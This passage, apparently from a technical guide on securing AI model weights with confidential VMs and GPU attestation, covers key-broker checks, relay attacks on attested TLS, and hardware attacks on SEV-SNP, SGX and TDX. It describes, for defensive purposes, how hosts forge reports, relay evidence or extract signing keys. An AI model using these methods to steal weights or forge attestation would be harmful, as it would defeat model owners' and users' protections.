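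3. The verifying program obtains the report from that device through the driver, and appraises it or sends it to a service.
4. The guest software sends no weights to the device until the appraisal succeeds.

The order matters because the owner can't learn anything about the VM from the GPU's report alone. Gu and colleagues traced the session to the driver at one end and the GSP at the other, but didn't test a relay of this kind. An owner should therefore have someone review the driver's authentication code, which NVIDIA publishes with the rest of its kernel driver.

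Once the session exists, the host can't swap the GPU without the guest noticing. NVIDIA (2025) explains in an operations guide for customers that the GPU must be reset before it allows a new session. The old keys don't work with a replacement GPU, so the guest needs a new session and a new appraisal.

### What a composite token adds

The client in a TDX VM can collect evidence from the VM and its GPUs and send both to Intel Trust Authority in one request. Intel appraises the TDX quote, forwards the GPU evidence to NRAS, checks the certificate on the NRAS response, and includes that response in its own signed token. The token in Intel's example is valid for five minutes.

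A key broker can apply one policy to a composite token that covers both the VM and the GPU. It also no longer has to match separate VM and GPU tokens, which an attacker might have taken from different requests. But the composite token doesn't prove that the GPU is attached to the VM. According to Intel, the GPU can be on the same server or a remote one, as long as its driver runs where the GPU is. The broker still has to check the VM's measurements and know that the measured software authenticates its own GPU.

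The token's overall result covers only the GPUs. In Intel's composite example, that result is "true", but the token's TDX section has the status OutOfDate and lists six security advisories. A broker that read only the overall result would release the key, even though the policy recommended earlier would reject the platform.

Token formats may soon become more uniform. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common set of claims for TDX VMs with NVIDIA GPUs on Microsoft Azure. It is still a draft, written by engineers at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA.

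### Who decides that the GPU is ready

Sources disagree about whether the GPU blocks its own use until someone has verified it. Asad and Grunseid write that the GPU releases its session keys "only after the attestation chain validates". If so, an owner could treat a working GPU as verified.

The driver and the GPU agree on their keys before the GPU's main firmware starts, so the keys exist before any verifier has received a report. A separate setting, the ready state, holds back CUDA programs. NVIDIA describes it as a value that the driver sets to track whether the system has passed attestation. The GPU doesn't appraise its own report and receives the outcome only from the guest.

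Google Cloud's instructions tell the user to confirm after each reboot that confidential mode is on, then run a command that sets the GPU to ready. The command works whether or not anyone has checked a certificate, so the setting proves little. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure attestation, so their remark doesn't outweigh these sources.

A GPU can therefore be running without having been verified. An administrator inside the VM, or a startup script written for convenience, can set the ready state without verifying the GPU. Whoever reviews the guest image has to find every place that sets this state and confirm that each one does so only after a successful appraisal. NVIDIA's own verifier follows this order by default. The broker should also require the appraisal result itself before it releases the key, rather than accept a message from the VM that the GPU is ready.

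### Eight GPUs and four switches

When a model is spread over several GPUs, the verifier also has to check that the evidence is complete. An eight-GPU H100 server in protected PCIe mode has twelve devices to verify: the GPUs and the four NVSwitches, each of which connects to every GPU. The evidence must cover:

- **Every GPU.** The broker has to know how many to expect. According to NVIDIA, the overall result applies to the whole request, which means the devices that someone submitted. Intel's sample policies check each GPU in the token, but none of them counts the GPUs.
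- **Every switch.** NVIDIA's *nvSwitch Claims* includes secure boot and debug results for each switch. Intel's composite token has no section for switches, and NVIDIA's *Attestation* refers users to a separate tool for them. An owner in protected PCIe mode therefore needs a second set of results.
- **One common mode.** Operators set the mode one device at a time. The commands in Lenovo Press' *Implementing NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Lenovo ThinkSystem Servers* first turn ordinary confidential mode off on each GPU and then turn protected PCIe mode on. If the second loop stops early, the remaining devices have neither.
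- **No unlisted device.** The measured guest software should list the NVIDIA devices it can see and refuse to start if one has no report. Intel's client for the C language stops with an error if any GPU is of an unsupported type. Intel describes no such error for its Go client, which collects evidence from the supported GPUs.

The number in a name such as "GPU-0" or "GPU-1" in a token is a position in the list of evidence, because NVIDIA orders the results to match that list. The name doesn't identify the hardware, so a faulty client could submit one GPU's report eight times and get eight passing entries. The broker should count distinct device identifiers, which are in a separate claim.

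NVIDIA also provides optional claims that list the switches each GPU is connected to and the GPUs each switch is connected to. On the H100 server, every GPU's claims should list the same four switches, and every switch's claims should list eight GPUs. These lists help because they come from the hardware, whereas software in the VM decides which reports to submit.

Blackwell GPUs encrypt their NVLink traffic, so a compromised switch should expose only ciphertext. This makes missing switch evidence less serious for the secrecy of the weights, but missing GPU evidence is just as serious.

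### Seven valid reports and one missing

Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples runs on the eight H100s. The inference server divides each weight matrix into eight parts, so each GPU receives 17.5 GB of the 140 GB. The script that sets protected PCIe mode fails on the last GPU, which stays in its ordinary mode. The client collects evidence only from the four switches and the seven GPUs that respond correctly.

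| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Every submitted GPU report has a valid chain, nonce and signature | Pass |
| All submitted measurements match the manifests | Pass |
| The overall result is "true" | Pass |
| All four switches pass | Pass |
| There are eight distinct GPU identifiers | Fail: seven |
| The number of GPUs on each switch's list equals the number of reports | Fail: eight on the list, seven reports |
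| The guest sees no NVIDIA device without a report | Fail: one |

A broker that applied only the first four checks would release the key. If the inference server then used all eight GPUs, the host could read 8.75 billion parameters from the last one's memory, along with the intermediate results the other GPUs send there. NVIDIA's driver might refuse to run this mixture of modes, but the broker can't tell from the token whether it would.

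Any one of the last three checks is enough to stop the release. The count is the easiest to add, since it takes one line in the policy. Only the check inside the guest also catches an extra device that the owner didn't expect. The broker shouldn't accept the operator's explanation that the eighth GPU is broken and idle, because the seven reports would look the same if the server were about to use that GPU. The operator has to correct the mode setting, reset the GPU and submit all twelve reports again.

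## Tying the evidence to a connection and releasing the weight key

The processor's and GPU's reports can pass every check and still reach the key broker from the wrong sender. The host carries all messages between the confidential VM and the broker, so it can forward a valid VM's reports and try to intercept the weight key the broker sends back.

### How a host relays a valid report

Suppose the host runs its own program alongside an approved VM. The program requests the weight key from the broker and receives a nonce. It then poses as the broker and passes the nonce to the VM, which returns a genuine report containing it. The program forwards that report to the broker. The signature, measurements and nonce are all correct, so a broker that checks nothing else sends the key to the host's program. Encrypting the connection doesn't help, because the program is at the other end. *Integrating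 Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018), which proposed putting SGX evidence into certificates, notes that an endpoint is far easier to subvert than a channel.

To prevent this, the VM creates a key pair in its private memory and ties the public key to the evidence:

report data = SHA-512(nonce ‖ public key)

The 64-byte hash exactly fills the report data field. The VM sends its public key with the report. The broker computes the same hash from the nonce it chose and the key it received, and refuses if the result differs from the report data. It then needs proof that the other party holds the private key. It can ask for a signature on a fresh message, or encrypt the weight key to the public key so that only the holder of the private key can decrypt it.

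The host's program now can't get the weight key. If it sends its own public key, the hash doesn't match, and if it passes on the VM's public key, it receives a ciphertext that it can't decrypt.

This works only if the approved software computes the hash from its own key. If callers could choose the report data, the host's program could have the VM attest the program's own key. The nonce and key should have fixed lengths, so that no two nonce-key pairs produce the same hash input. If the report data already contains a virtual TPM's key, the TPM has to sign the hash instead.

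AMD's firmware signs the report data without interpreting them, so the report doesn't show how the VM generated its key. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) point to a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors, CVE-2025-62626. Some forms of an instruction that supplies random numbers could return insufficiently random values while signalling success. If a VM built its key from such values, an attacker might be able to guess the key.

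### Attested TLS

TLS is the protocol that encrypts HTTPS connections. In TLS 1.3, the server signs the opening messages, or handshake, with a long-lived certificate key. The two sides derive the connection's encryption keys from a fresh Diffie-Hellman exchange. Attested TLS adds evidence to the handshake, often by using the certificate's public key as the public key in the formula above.

An attacker who has copied the certificate's private key can defeat that design. It answers the client with its own Diffie-Hellman value, signs the handshake with the copied key, and forwards the client's nonce to the real VM, which returns fresh evidence for the same certificate key. The client's checks all pass. The attacker reads the prompt, sends it to the real service, and returns the real answer, so the user notices nothing. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS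 Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, call this an endpoint-substitution relay. (They are a different team from the one that tested the H100.)

The CVE Program's *CoCoS attested TLS is vulnerable to relay attacks* (2026) describes this weakness in Cocos AI, a confidential computing system for AI that runs on both AMD and Intel machines. The attacker must first extract the private key, for example through physical access or a side channel. No patch was available at publication.

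Sardar and colleagues tested seven ways of tying evidence to a TLS handshake, using ProVerif, a tool that searches formal models of protocols for attacks. All seven, including the combination of nonce and public key, failed once the private key could leak. They list Edgeless Systems' Contrast and an updated specification from Meta among the designs that use this combination.

The formula is still useful despite their finding, because it stops every attacker who lacks the private key. An attacker who can read the VM's private memory could often take the prompts or weights directly. But keys also leak in other ways. Sardar (2026) notes in a slide presentation that the binding gives no protection if someone supplies the private key from outside the VM. A copied certificate key also keeps working on later connections.

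The draft by Sardar and colleagues makes the problem look somewhat more widespread than its evidence supports. Three of its 14 published entries record the same Cocos AI flaw in different databases, and another concerns container policies that fail to detect some substituted images.

The remedy is to tie the evidence to the current connection. Sardar and colleagues recommend attesting after the handshake and including in the evidence a secret that only the two ends of the connection share. A relaying attacker shares one secret with the client and another with the VM, so the VM's evidence doesn't match the client's connection.

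Gu, Chen and colleagues instead have the VM attest the Diffie-Hellman value that it sent on this connection. Their system, TLSLatch, accepts only values that it has detected being sent on a live connection in the VM, and holds back the client's data until the evidence passes verification. They argue that this public value is enough as long as its private half stays in the VM. Sardar and colleagues consider a shared secret necessary, but this binding isn't among the seven they tested, so the disagreement is unresolved. With either method, an attacker needs more than a stolen certificate key.

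The VM can create a new key pair each time it requests a weight key and delete the pair afterwards. An attacker then has only a few seconds to steal the private key.

### What a proxy can read

Many services put a load balancer or gateway in front of their VMs, and NVIDIA's reference design allows for one. If that machine decrypts TLS, it can read the prompts, even when the VM behind it has valid attestation evidence.

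A client can avoid this by encrypting each request to a public key that the VM has attested. Oblivious HTTP is a standard format for such requests. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes a service in which the VM generates a key pair and puts the public key in its attestation evidence. A proxy on the customer's side checks the evidence, encrypts the request to that key, and sends it through Cohere's load balancer.

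| Arrangement | Where decryption happens | What the machine in between can read |
|---|---|---|
| TLS passes through the load balancer | In the confidential VM | Network addresses, timing and message sizes |
| The gateway decrypts TLS | At the gateway | Prompts and answers |
| The gateway decrypts TLS, but the client has also encrypted the request to an attested key | The outer layer at the gateway, the inner layer in the VM | Outer headers, timing and message sizes |

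With an inner layer of encryption, an operator can keep an ordinary gateway for routing and billing, and a thief with only the gateway's certificate key still can't read the requests. But one attested key may protect many requests, whereas the temporary keys of a TLS connection protect only that connection. If the attested key leaks, an attacker can read all of those requests, including any recorded earlier.

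Encrypting twice also takes time. Gu, Chen and colleagues found that TLSLatch completed 64 MB requests in 44 to 82% less time than a version of Alibaba Cloud's design, which encrypts each payload separately. Some of that gap must come from Base64, a text encoding that makes the payload about a third longer. Few prompts are close to 64 MB, and the server used Hygon processors, so the figures may differ on AMD or Intel machines.

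### A complete key release

The following exchange combines the scheme that Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend with the messages of the Confidential Containers project's key broker, as Ortiz outlines them in a presentation.

1. The model owner encrypts the weights with a random data key and uploads the ciphertext to the host's storage.
2. The owner sends the data key to the broker, with a policy that says which VMs may receive it.
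3. The host starts the VM, the processor measures its initial contents, and the VM asks the broker for a challenge.
4. The broker replies with a nonce.
5. The VM creates a key pair and requests a processor report containing SHA-512(nonce ‖ public key). It also collects fresh GPU evidence, and sends everything to the broker with the public key.
6. The broker has a verifier appraise the evidence. If it passes, the broker returns a signed token to the VM.
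7. The VM presents the token and names the key it wants.
8. The broker applies the policy for that key, encrypts the data key to the attested public key, and sends the result.
9. The VM recovers the data key, fetches the encrypted weights, and decrypts them in private memory. It then sends them to the GPU over their encrypted session.

In step 8, the broker must encrypt the data key to the public key that the verifier checked. If it accepted a new public key along with the token, anyone who copied the token could supply their own public key and decrypt the data key.

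The owner can also encrypt the data key under a second key that never leaves the broker, and store the encrypted data key next to the weights. The VM then sends the encrypted data key to the broker, which decrypts it and re-encrypts it for the VM.

Each omitted check gives the host a different way in:

| If nobody checks | The host can |
|---|---|
| The processor's signature, firmware and debug setting | Forge the evidence, exploit an old flaw, or read the VM's memory through debugging |
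| The software measurements | Run a program that receives the key and copies the weights out |
| The GPU evidence | Have the VM load the weights onto an unprotected GPU |
| The nonce | Replay an old report, which is useful if the matching private key has since leaked |
| The hash in the report data | Send its own public key with another VM's report |
| Possession of the private key | Receive a key that the broker sends without encrypting it to the attested key |
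| Which weight key this VM may have | Use a VM approved for one model to obtain the key to another |
| The integrity of the decrypted weights | Supply altered weights |

In August 2026, Cocos AI's developers published an advisory about a verifier that could accept AMD evidence with empty or missing report data. According to Sardar and colleagues, the flaw received a severity score of 9.1 out of 10.

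It is difficult to choose the right key for each program when one VM runs several. Confidential AI, a company that runs Kubernetes in confidential VMs, explains in *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* that its launch measurement covers a whole machine, or node, so two pods (groups of containers) on the same node have the same measurement. If the broker checked only that measurement, any pod could fetch any other pod's secrets. The company's broker therefore also requires proof of the exact container image and its arguments, so the approved inference server doesn't get the key if someone starts it with different options.

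Approved software can also run on the wrong machine. A thief could buy a genuine server, start the model owner's public VM image on it, and attack the hardware in private. The IETF's *RFC 9334* warns that a manufacturer's endorsement isn't always enough to authorise a device, just as a company might not let every healthy laptop of a certain brand onto its network. The model owner should also list the chips it accepts, or require proof of who owns the machine.

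*TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes such proof of ownership as a defence against both physical and relay attacks. The defence assumes that the owning organisation is trustworthy, so it protects against thieves elsewhere but not against a dishonest operator.

### The model owner's check and the user's check

The model owner verifies the VM before releasing the weights, and a user verifies it before sending a prompt. The same VM can pass one check and fail the other. For example, an inference server that keeps the weights secret but logs every prompt may satisfy the owner's policy but fail the user's.

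| | Model owner | User |
|---|---|---|
| Secret at risk | The weights, which the owner can't change after a theft | Prompts and answers, which the user can stop sending |
| Main question about the software | Can it send the weights out? | Can it store or send out my prompts? |
| Whom the policy guards against | The operator and users | The operator and the model owner |
| Which model is loaded | The owner's key decrypts only its own model | The user needs a digest of the model |
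| Which machines are acceptable | The owner can list specific chips | The user usually has no such list |
| When to check | Before every key release | Before sending on each new connection |

Users depend on whoever wrote their verifier. Cohere's proxy runs on the customer's machine and does not connect if the evidence fails verification, but a customer who hasn't reviewed the proxy's code is trusting Cohere to have written it honestly. Cohere also attaches an attestation certificate to each response. An application can check the certificate before relying on the answer, but the prompt has already been sent by then.

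The user can't delegate the decision to the model owner's broker either, because a successful key release shows that the VM met the owner's policy, which may not cover prompts.

### Background check or passport

Cohere uses both message routes that the IETF describes. On AMD machines it uses a background check, in which the customer's proxy sends a nonce, receives the evidence, appraises the processor's part itself, and sends the GPU's part to NVIDIA's service. On Intel machines it uses a passport, in which the VM obtains a token from Intel Trust Authority and the proxy checks Intel's signature and the key named in the token.

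A passport suits a service with many users, because the VM can present the same token to all of them and each user needs to trust only the token's issuer. If the issuer is briefly unavailable, existing tokens still work until they expire. However, a token may be a few minutes old when a user receives it. The VM must also prove that it holds the private key matching the public key in the token, or anyone who copied the token could present it.

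For weights, the background-check model is the better choice. Key releases are rare and irreversible, so the broker can reasonably request new evidence and apply the newest policy each time. The IETF's *SEAT Use Cases* (2026), a working draft on adding attestation to secure connections, calls this model essential where maximum freshness matters.

Some customers may not want to trust the company that issues the tokens. Intel offers to use SGX quotes to prove that unmodified code in Intel enclaves issued a given token. This would expose a rogue administrator at the attestation service, but customers would still rely on Intel's hardware and signing keys.

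### How long a result lasts

A relying party can judge how old evidence is from a timestamp, a nonce or an epoch ID (a value that a trusted service sends to everyone at regular intervals). Timestamps are risky because, as RFC 9334 notes, many TEEs have no clock of their own and would have to take the time from the host. A broker that uses nonces needs only its own clock. If it sends a nonce at 12:00:00 and allows 30 seconds, it refuses to act on the result after 12:00:30. With epoch IDs, the broker doesn't have to remember a nonce for each of thousands of VMs, but a VM can reuse an ID until the next one arrives.

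All three methods show when the signature was made, not when the measurements were taken, so Cohere's claim that its frequent checks reflect the environment's current state is only partly right. The claim holds for the signing key and the platform's reported version, but an attacker might be able to take over a program in the VM after launch without changing any measurement.

The client also needs to limit how long it relies on an attestation result. In TLSLatch, requests on an accepted connection rely on the original check, and replacing the connection's encryption keys doesn't renew it. A client that keeps a connection open for a week is therefore relying on week-old evidence until it reconnects. Gu, Chen and colleagues also offer a faster mode that checks many connections together afterwards. It can reveal a relay, but by then the attacker may already have read the prompts.

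Suppose a chip maker announces a firmware flaw on Monday. The broker's administrator raises the minimum firmware version, so VMs on older firmware can no longer obtain the key. But VMs that started on Sunday still have the weights in memory. The owner has to ask the operator to stop them, install the fix, and start new VMs that attest again. If the operator refuses, the owner can only withhold keys for future models.

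A released key can't be recalled, because the recipient may have copied it. Re-encrypting the weights under a new key protects the new files, but anyone who has the old key and an old copy of the ciphertext can still decrypt the model. Using different keys for different sites and model versions limits what one leaked key can decrypt.

The owner could have the approved software erase the weights unless the broker renews its permission every hour. This would help if an operator forgets to update, but a hostile operator might slow the VM's clock or use the flaw to copy the weights before the hour is up.

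The VM should attest again after a restart, a GPU reset or a firmware update, and whenever the broker's policy changes. The administrator must remove flawed VM images from the policy. Otherwise, an attacker could start one to obtain the key, in what Pattern Labs and Anthropic call a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack.

### Who controls the broker

Anyone who can edit the broker's policy can add the measurement of their own program and receive the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to keep the keys:

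| Location | Advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's key service, in the model owner's account | Often has built-in support for attestation | The provider, or anyone who takes over the account, can grant themselves access |
| The owner's own server | The provider can't edit the policy | The owner must build a secure service and validate evidence correctly |
| Inside the TEE | The key never leaves protected memory | The owner must still build the service, and may have no persistent storage for its keys |

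One example of the first risk is an owner whose Amazon Web Services administrator account has been compromised. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket, changes the policy on the matching key, and decrypts them. This doesn't involve a confidential VM, so there is no attestation check to stop the attacker.

The broker and the key store may also be separate systems. In Red Hat's *Introduction to attestation*, the broker fetches a secret from a key management service after the VM passes its checks. An administrator of that service might be able to take the key without going through the broker, so the owner has to restrict access to both.

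Confidential AI runs the broker in a confidential VM. The owner can then attest the broker before giving it a key, which rules out a broker that secretly ignores its policy. Attestation doesn't determine who may change the policy, so the broker's measured code should accept only policies signed by the owner, with a signing key that the host's administrators can't use. For valuable models, it could require signatures from two people.

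NVIDIA wants each release or refusal recorded with the key, the request and the policy version, so that an owner can trace an unexpected release to the rule that allowed it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the key service offline for the riskiest models and connecting it only when a VM needs to decrypt the weights. An attacker who gained access to the policy would then have to wait until the service was connected, when the owner's staff are more likely to be watching.

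## Attacks that leave a valid report

A key broker can carry out every check described so far and still send the weight key to an attacker. In several published attacks, a genuine AMD processor signs a report with a false measurement. In others, the attacker steals a signing key and uses it to sign a forged report, or waits until the broker has approved a VM and then breaks into the VM. The signature is valid in all these cases, so the verifier needs some other way to detect the attack or rule it out.

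### Memory modules that overstate their size

When a server starts, its firmware reads the size of each memory module from a small chip on the module. In *BadRAM*, De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues (2025) changed the data on this chip so that a module appeared larger than it was. The processor then used extra addresses that led to memory cells that already had another address.

The equipment cost about $10, and the attacker needed access to the module only once. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* also lists two routes that may not involve opening the server. One is kernel-level access on a machine with a non-compliant memory module, and the other is control of the component that authorises firmware updates.

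An alias like this lets the host get past the reverse map table (RMP), AMD's record of who owns each page. The most valuable target is the guest context page, which AMD's secure processor keeps for each VM to store its launch measurement and policy. Schlüter and Shinde explain that the secure processor encrypts this page but doesn't check it for changes, so only the RMP protects it from alteration. The host can therefore save the encrypted measurement of an approved VM and write it over the measurement of a malicious one. The secure processor then signs a report containing the approved VM's measurement, although the malicious VM is running different software.

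AMD rated the flaw, CVE-2024-21944, as medium severity (5.3 out of 10), based on a high impact on integrity and none on confidentiality. This rating understates the danger to a model owner, because a broker that accepts the false report sends the attacker the weight key.

AMD's firmware can now check for aliases when the machine starts, and it sets the alias-check flag in the attestation report only if the check finishes and finds none. A verifier that requires the flag will reject a machine with a false memory size. According to *Rogue Memory*, a web page about the attack, Intel's boot-time alias check and the protection marks stored in memory already defended SGX and TDX servers.

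### How the boundary designs fare under aliasing

Page-by-page and address-range designs can both fail when one memory cell has two addresses. *Supporting Intel(r) SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (2025) describes two cases in SGX's reserved range. If an address outside the range maps to cells inside it, ordinary software can reach an enclave's data while passing the range check. If two addresses inside the range map to the same cells, a malicious enclave can reach another enclave's page.

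Intel counters an alias from outside by storing a bit with each line of memory to show whether SGX wrote the line. Like TDX's ownership bit, this bit stays with the data, so it is the same whichever address the host uses. AMD looks up the owner by address, so an alias has its own RMP entry and can have a different owner.

The vTOM boundary makes no difference here, because it applies to guest addresses before the processor translates them to physical ones. A vTOM guest relies on the same RMP as a guest that uses the C-bit, so it has the same weakness.

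A check for memory aliases at boot can't detect one created later. Battering RAM, a 2025 attack by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses an interposer, a device that sits between a memory module and its socket. The interposer behaves normally while the server starts, so it passes the checks. According to The Hacker News (2025), the attacker can then switch it to redirect protected addresses on SGX and SEV-SNP machines with DDR4 memory. KU Leuven says the device costs less than 50 euros and the attack requires only limited physical access to the motherboard.

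The damage depends on how many encryption keys the machine uses. All SGX enclaves share one key, so an attacker's enclave can decrypt another enclave's data if an alias leads to it. Intel describes the result as arbitrary read and write access to SGX-protected memory. Each SEV-SNP guest has its own key, so the attacker can replay or corrupt a guest's data but can't decrypt it just by redirecting an address. Replay is still enough to forge a measurement, as BadRAM did.

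| Design | How the hardware identifies protected memory | Alias present at boot | Alias switched on later |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEV-SNP, with the C-bit or vTOM | RMP entry for the physical address | Gets past the RMP unless the firmware checks for aliases | Gets past the RMP, as in Battering RAM |
| SGX | Reserved range, plus a bit stored with each line | Boot check and stored bit stop it | Exposes enclaves, as in Battering RAM |
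| TDX | Ownership bit stored with each line | Boot check and stored bit stop it | Not tested by Battering RAM, which needs DDR4 |

Intel says the cryptographic integrity mode of its memory encryption gives some protection against aliasing because the mode's authentication code depends on the physical address. But the mode doesn't stop replay at the same address.

### Encryption that repeats itself

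Battering RAM tampers with memory traffic, but an attacker can also steal secrets by recording it. Current server processors from both Intel and AMD encrypt memory deterministically:

ciphertext = E(key, physical address, plaintext)

The encryption formula stays the same from one write to the next, so someone recording the bus traffic can recognise a repeated value, and old ciphertext remains valid. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) attributes the bus attacks to this lack of integrity and freshness.

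Suppose a signing program uses a secret key one bit at a time and writes each bit, padded with zeros, to the same memory block. Someone recording the bus sees only two different ciphertexts in that block. Their order narrows the key to two candidates, because the attacker doesn't know which ciphertext stands for 0 and which for 1. Programmers usually write such code so that its timing doesn't depend on the key, but that doesn't change what the code stores in memory.

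WireTap, another 2025 attack, exploited this weakness in SGX. Researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University recorded the DDR4 traffic of Intel's third-generation Xeon processors and built a dictionary linking ciphertexts to likely plaintexts. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that they extracted the machine's attestation key with second-hand electronics costing less than $1,000.

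The researchers then extended the method to DDR5, the memory in newer servers, in an attack called TEE.fail. According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), the attack applies to fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and to Xeon 6. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the equipment again costs less than $1,000 and that the researchers extracted keys from both TDX and SEV-SNP machines. Schneier points out in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attacker also needs control of the operating system's kernel. A hostile operator already has that control on the host.

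Small secrets that a program uses repeatedly are a better target for a ciphertext dictionary than the weights, and one of those secrets may be enough to obtain all the weights.

Intel's older SGX for personal computers resisted this kind of attack by changing an input to the cipher at every write, so the same data never produced the same ciphertext twice. Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow, according to *TEE Anchor*. *When Memory Lies*, a talk about BadRAM, explains that later designs weakened memory encryption to protect much larger memories.

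*SecDDR* (2022) proposes another remedy, in which the processor and the memory module share a key and a counter and authenticate the traffic between them. This should stop replay, but it requires new processors and memory modules, so it can't help an owner whose model runs on today's servers.

### What a thief can do with an attestation key

A leaked memory page exposes only a tiny part of a model, but a thief with a stolen attestation key can obtain the entire model and any other model whose broker accepts reports signed with that key.

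In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted Intel's provisioning certification key from a TDX machine with the status UpToDate. This key certifies the key that signs the machine's quotes, so they could sign SGX and TDX reports with any contents they chose.

A thief with such a key can write a quote with the approved measurements, a current firmware version and debugging turned off. The report data can contain the broker's nonce and the thief's public key, so the broker encrypts the weight key to the thief. Neither the nonce nor the proof that the recipient holds the private key prevents this, because the thief does hold it. The program that receives the weights can run on an ordinary computer with no protected memory.

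An attacker can also buy a server, extract its key in private, and use the key to impersonate a machine in a well-guarded data centre. Revocation helps only after Intel learns which key was extracted, and a careful attacker gives Intel no reason to investigate. If a firmware update changes the key, the attacker must extract the new one, which is possible as long as they still have the server.

AMD's attestation key is harder to take from the memory bus than Intel's. According to *TEE Anchor*, SGX and TDX machines keep the key in main memory, where an interposer can reach it. On AMD machines, the secure processor signs the reports itself. TEE.fail can still expose keys that software uses inside an AMD guest, possibly including the private key that decrypts the broker's message, although the guest may use that key only once.

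The theft also undermines evidence about the GPU. SecurityWeek reports that attackers can use the keys extracted from the processor to compromise NVIDIA's confidential computing. A model owner relies on a GPU's report because approved software in the VM has authenticated the GPU attached to it. With a forged quote, an attacker can claim to be running that software. The attacker can then pass the broker's nonce to a genuine H100 elsewhere, add its report to the forged quote, and load the weights onto an unprotected GPU. The H100's report passes every check, so a broker that doubts the processor's key should treat GPU evidence as worthless.

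### Faults in AMD's page ownership table

Some attacks on SEV-SNP need no equipment because the host can break the reverse map table (RMP) with software. The table is in ordinary memory, and its own entries normally mark its pages as off limits to the host. Those entries don't exist yet while the machine is creating the table, so the secure processor has to block the host in some other way.

In RMPocalypse, Schlüter and Shinde found that this temporary barrier stopped writes only at the memory controller, so data already waiting in the processor's caches could reach the table after the barrier was lifted. Changing one entry was enough to make the whole table writable. They confirmed the flaw on Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5, the three generations of AMD processor that supported SEV-SNP.

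With the table open, they broke SEV-SNP in four ways:

- They switched on debugging in a running VM, after which the host could read and change all its memory.
- They replaced a malicious VM's measurement with an approved one.
- They returned a virtual processor to an earlier state.
- They put their own code into a VM's kernel.

The debugging attack starts after attestation, so the broker has already seen a policy that forbids debugging. The host can't choose the new policy because the context page is encrypted, but each change to the ciphertext scrambles the decrypted value and has a 50% chance of flipping the debug bit. The chance of success within ten attempts is 1 − (1/2)^10, or 99.9%, and ten attempts take at most 7.2 milliseconds. The host can restore the original page afterwards, so the broker can't rely on a later report to reveal the attack.

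Schlüter and Shinde reported the flaw to AMD in February 2025. AMD assigned it CVE-2025-0033 and, according to The Hacker News (2025), has released fixes. A verifier should set its minimum versions at or above those AMD lists for this flaw.

*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) attacked the same table, the RMP, in a different way. A server's motherboard firmware, UEFI, sets some of the rules that determine whether a memory request goes to the memory chips or to a device. The firmware should then lock these rules, but the secure processor didn't check that it had. Schlüter and colleagues modified the firmware to leave the rules unlocked and diverted the secure processor's writes while it set up the RMP. The secure processor reported success, although the table in memory still held what the host had put there.

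They used this to forge measurements, which worked every time, and to switch on debugging. The debugging attack averaged 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds over 1,006 trials. They tested only a Zen 5 machine because they had no suitable motherboard for the older generations.

A verifier can't check for the modified firmware directly, because AMD treats UEFI as untrusted and SEV-SNP doesn't verify it. Some motherboards accept only firmware signed by their manufacturer, but SEV-SNP doesn't check whether a board enforces this, and large cloud providers often design their own boards. AMD has to fix the problem. Schlüter and colleagues recommend that the secure processor confirm the lock, or set it itself, before creating the table. They reported the problem in August 2025, and AMD planned to issue CVE-2025-54510.

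The test machine for the newer attack ran the same SEV firmware version as the one in the RMPocalypse tests. A policy that requires the RMPocalypse fix may therefore still admit machines vulnerable to the newer attack, so the verifier should check for both fixes.

Intel also treats UEFI as untrusted, but uses its own signed code to check the machine's configuration. Schlüter and colleagues couldn't test that code because it is closed-source. In an earlier review, Google found no weakness of this kind in TDX but criticised the lack of specifications and source code.

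### A root secret extracted from EPYC Milan

Requiring a minimum firmware version works on AMD machines because old firmware can't produce a newer version's signing key. With a single firmware component at version v, the secure processor hashes a root seed in the chip 255 − v times to get the seed for that version's key. That is 232 hashes at version 23 and 250 at version 5. An attacker who takes over version 5 would have to reverse 18 hashes to get the seed for version 23, which nobody knows how to do. The full calculation repeats this process for each firmware layer.

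An attacker who has the root seed can calculate the key for every version. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021) describes taking endorsement keys from AMD chips by physically disturbing the hardware. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the root seed with software alone from EPYC Milan, the first processor generation with SEV-SNP. They loaded old firmware with a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021 and ran their own code on the secure processor. The chip restricted reads of the fuses (permanent memory cells) that protect its secrets but didn't properly restrict writes, which let them recover the seed.

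The attacker needs control of the host and its firmware storage, which an operator normally has. With that control, Shen and Qin could forge a valid report for any firmware version. They told AMD about the firmware-loading flaw in January 2026 and about the fuses in April. AMD published a security brief on the firmware-loading flaw.

On Milan machines, comparing the reported version with the signing certificate no longer works once someone has extracted the seed. Updating the firmware doesn't help, because an operator can reinstall the old version for long enough to extract the seed. The shared VLEK that AMD issues to a cloud provider isn't a safe alternative, because its delivery relies on the chip's own key, as Shen and Qin explain. An owner of valuable weights should exclude Milan unless it trusts the operator.

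### What a verifier can add

No single check covers all these attacks, and some leave nothing in the evidence that a verifier could detect.

| Attack | Most useful check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | The alias-check flag in AMD's report | Aliases created after boot |
| Battering RAM | Signed evidence of cryptographic integrity on Intel, if available | AMD machines, and replay at the same address |
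| WireTap and TEE.fail | A list of known chips | An attack by the operator of a listed machine |
| RMPocalypse | Firmware with the fix for CVE-2025-0033 | Forged versions on Milan |
| FABRICKED | Firmware with the fix for CVE-2025-54510 | The generations nobody has tested |
| Root seed extraction | Refusing Milan, or a list of known chips | With a list, an attack by the operator of a listed machine |

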